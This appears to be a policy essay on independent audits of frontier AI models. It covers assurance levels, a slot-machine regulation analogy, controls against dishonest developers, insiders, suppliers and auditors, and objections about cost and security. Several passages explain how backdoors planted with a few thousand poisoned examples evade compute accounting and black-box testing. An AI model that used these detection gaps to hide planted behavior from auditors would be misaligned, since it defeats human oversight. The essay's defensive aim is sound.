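Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. They call these grades AI Assurance Levels, and in January 2026 they estimated when each might become practical.

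| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor takes on trust | Practical when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks with one system, mostly through prompts, and some internal information | Most of what the company states | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months, with some internals, sample logs, documents and interviews | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving | Early to mid-2026 |
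| 3, high | Years, with the weights of every model and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous verification that assumes the company may cheat | The hardware supply chain and the cryptographic tools are sound | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the last two levels assumed large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues called the first level the peak of current practice because the best outside assessments at the time lasted a few weeks, covered one system and relied heavily on the company's own statements. They said such an audit can't detect intentional concealment.

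METR has since spent eleven weeks on interviews and internal records, which looks more like the second level, at least for the one question it studied, though a second-level auditor also confirms that the examined model is the one in use. Second-level auditors still assume that the company isn't deceiving anyone, so moving up from the first level helps a lot against carelessness but much less against a dishonest developer.

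The fourth level needs tamper-evident logs throughout the company's computers, chips that can prove what they are running, and laboratories that take some of those chips apart to look for tampering. Several audit teams would work without sharing tools or staff, make unannounced inspections, and pay rewards to whistleblowers. Parts of this system exist, but nobody has assembled all of it at a frontier developer. Producing a proof of a full training run is still far too slow, and the chips' protections are weakest against whoever physically holds them.

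The proposal's fourth level cannot rule out all concealed behavior, although the proposal's summary says it can rule out materially significant deception. The detailed version states that no verification system gives absolute guarantees, and its sample conclusion is about whether a company stayed within an agreed limit on computing power. A company could pass that check honestly and still have 250 poisoned documents in its declared training data.

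A limit on computing power is also a poor way to find a small change. DeepSeek trained V4 on 33 trillion tokens. Wang and Mannby planted their backdoor with 2,520 examples. If each example had 1,000 tokens and the model were the same size as V4, training on them once would take about one thirteen-millionth of the computing power of a run like V4's. An auditor could not detect so small an amount through any practical accounting of a company's chips.

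### Slot machines and AI audits, control by control

| Control | Slot machine in Nevada | Frontier model, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Rules on odds and randomness, plus a sworn description of the device | Company policies and broad safety claims |
| Source or weights | The laboratory reads all the source code | Usually prompts and answers; a few evaluators see more |
| Rebuild | The laboratory compiles the source or watches the manufacturer do it | No published case of an outsider repeating a frontier training run |
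| Identity of the deployed copy | Machines and inspectors compare hashes | Customers generally rely on the developer's word |
| Change approval | The state approves changes, though some go live before a laboratory tests them | The developer decides whether a change needs a new audit |
| Outcome monitoring | Payout totals on the machine and a central system | The developer's own monitoring, parts of which it may share |
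| Auditor independence | No financial interest in manufacturers, but the manufacturer pays the fee | No general rule; access depends on the developer |
| Vetting of staff | Background checks and a one-year restriction for former employees | Whatever the evaluator and developer agree |
| Penalties for false statements | Perjury, fines and loss of a license | Fines in California for some statements about catastrophic risk |

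AI auditors could fairly quickly copy most of the improvements in the right-hand column from the middle column, but not the one in the first row. A government can license auditors, run background checks and punish false statements without any new mathematics. Hashing deployed models requires new equipment and some cooperation, but no scientific breakthrough.

A slot machine's specification is short, so a reviewer who finds that the result depends on the last ten bets has found a violation. A language model's answer is supposed to depend on everything in the prompt. The model should write differently for a child than for a lawyer, and for one programmer than for a team of AI agents. Dependence on the prompt is therefore not suspicious in itself, and the auditor has to judge whether each instance is legitimate.

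Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone can clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She is writing about loss of control, but the same problem arises with planted behavior.

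Developers could still write narrow rules that an auditor can test. For example, a rule might require that the rate of security flaws in a model's code not depend on who will use the code. The auditor would give the model the same tasks in two settings and compare the results. If the normal rate of flawed programs is 5% and a trigger raises it to 10%, the auditor needs about 435 programs in each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing one suspected trigger this way is practical, but the auditor still has to think of the right setting. Testing thousands of settings would produce many false alarms unless the auditor ran further tests.

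The analogy also fails on timing. Players can't use a slot machine while it is in a laboratory waiting for approval, but a developer can use a new model for its own research long before release. A planted behavior could therefore do harm before an audit of the public product begins. A developer also has many models, and Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly clears the best-known model while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company.

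### The minimum controls against each adversary

Against a dishonest developer, the auditor can't rely on anything that only the developer has checked. The auditor needs at least the following:

- The complete training record, including data, code, checkpoints and every later round of fine-tuning. The developer has to commit to its hashes in advance.
- A rerun of the training, with random numbers that the developer didn't choose alone. Sampling is a reasonable compromise for the long first stage. Small rounds of fine-tuning are cheap enough to repeat in full, and they are an easy place to plant something.
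- An unbroken chain of hashes from the last checkpoint to the model that customers use, along with its system prompt, filters and routing software.
- A search of the data and the finished model, with some tools and test prompts that the developer has never seen.

With all of these, an auditor may report that the deployed model came from the declared data and code, within the limits of any sampling, and that a search found no concealed behavior, but not that there is none. Without the rerun, the training record is only the developer's unverified account. Without the chain of hashes, the verdict applies only to the copy the auditor examined. An auditor who had only black-box access can conclude only that certain tests found nothing, and the report should list those tests.

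An insider at the developer is easier to deal with because most colleagues are honest. No one person should be able to change the training data, code or weights alone, and the system should record each change in a log that the people making changes can't edit. The auditor should check that the company enforced these rules, including for administrators, and have a second team rebuild or at least re-hash the final model. Interviews are useful because a colleague may have noticed something odd. If the logs are missing or editable, the auditor can say that the company's procedures look sound on paper, but can't rule out that one employee bypassed them.

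To check for a compromised supplier, the auditor needs a list of datasets, base models and AI-generated training data, with hashes and a record of who could alter each item. The auditor should get copies of important items directly from their sources and examine the ones that strangers could have changed. A base model from another company needs its own audit. If it hasn't had one, the report may cover what the developer added but must exclude behavior already in the base model.

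Harris's scheme shows how to guard against an insider at the auditor. Two people with separate tools should do the critical checks, and someone else should hash the model before and after the visit. Auditors often need to fine-tune a model, so they should work on a disposable copy that can never reach customers. A second audit organization should repeat a sample of the work. If only one team had access, a regulator can't rule out from its report that the team tampered with the model or gave a false verdict, and should know that the result depends on the team's honesty.

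### The objections to deep access

Developers have good reason to worry about theft. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of giving evaluators access, including stolen models, stolen passwords, accidental leaks, and access that continues after it should have ended. Attackers also target evaluators: METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses.

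The risk of someone stealing the weights is manageable because they are so large. V4's 1.6 trillion weights would fill about 1.6 terabytes at one byte each. If auditors work in a sealed room and can take out at most 100 megabytes of results a day, smuggling out the whole model would take about 44 years. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator does, and interfaces that let evaluators study a model's internals without handing over the weights.

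If an auditor working on-site uses the developer's computers, a dishonest developer can watch the private tests or alter their results. Secure enclaves, the protected areas in some chips, could hide the model's weights from the auditor and the tests from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report a trial of this approach with Anthropic and the UK institute, but it covered only small systems that weren't in public use. Until enclaves can handle frontier models, auditors should bring their own equipment into the sealed room and leave it there, so that neither side has to reveal its secrets.

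Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights, because a valuable training method may fit in a sentence that an auditor can remember. An auditor who works for several companies could accidentally pass one on. Developers can split the work so that few people see the whole process, and impose waiting periods before auditors join a competitor. They can also disclose sensitive information to a limited audience without publishing it. Slot machine manufacturers give laboratories their full source code, and Brundage and colleagues propose that at the third level an oversight body should receive unredacted audit reports. Such a body would have been a suitable recipient for the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

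Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. These costs are small for a frontier developer but heavy for a startup. They probably don't include much retraining. If a training run cost $500 million in computing power, repeating a tenth of it would cost about $50 million. Regulators should therefore reserve reruns for the most consequential models and push developers to make training reproducible, so that auditors can learn more from repeating a small part of it.

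Delay is a stronger objection, since a second-level audit takes months and companies release models more often than that. But auditors can do much of the work during training. If they collect hashes and rerun training segments as they finish, the work left for release day is mainly to test the final model and confirm its identity. Developers could release minor updates before they are audited if they have already committed to the updates' hashes and records, as Nevada allows for some online gaming software.

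The most serious objection to the arrangements of 2026 is that auditors will become too close to the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has social ties to AI companies, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

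METR's record is better than this suggests. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and it took no payment for the November assessment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Still, METR says that its need for good relationships with companies affected its spring report, including which redactions it resisted. An honest evaluator can work under those conditions if the developer is also honest, but to catch a dishonest developer, it needs a legal right to gain and keep access, a fee that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, and a regulator that assigns auditors to developers.

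Whistleblowers can help where inspection fails, unless the person who planted the behavior acted alone. Planting a behavior in a frontier model may take several people, and any of them can describe it without solving a cryptographic problem. Larry Volk's murder shows the risks informants run. A useful reporting channel therefore has to lead outside the company, protect the person's identity and pay enough to make up for a lost career.

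Liability gives the remaining people a reason to ask questions. Regulators could require named executives and lead engineers to swear that the training record is complete, that the audited model is the one customers use, and that they know of no behavior hidden from the auditors. Because these statements are short and factual, a court could decide whether they were false, even though nobody can write down everything a model should do.
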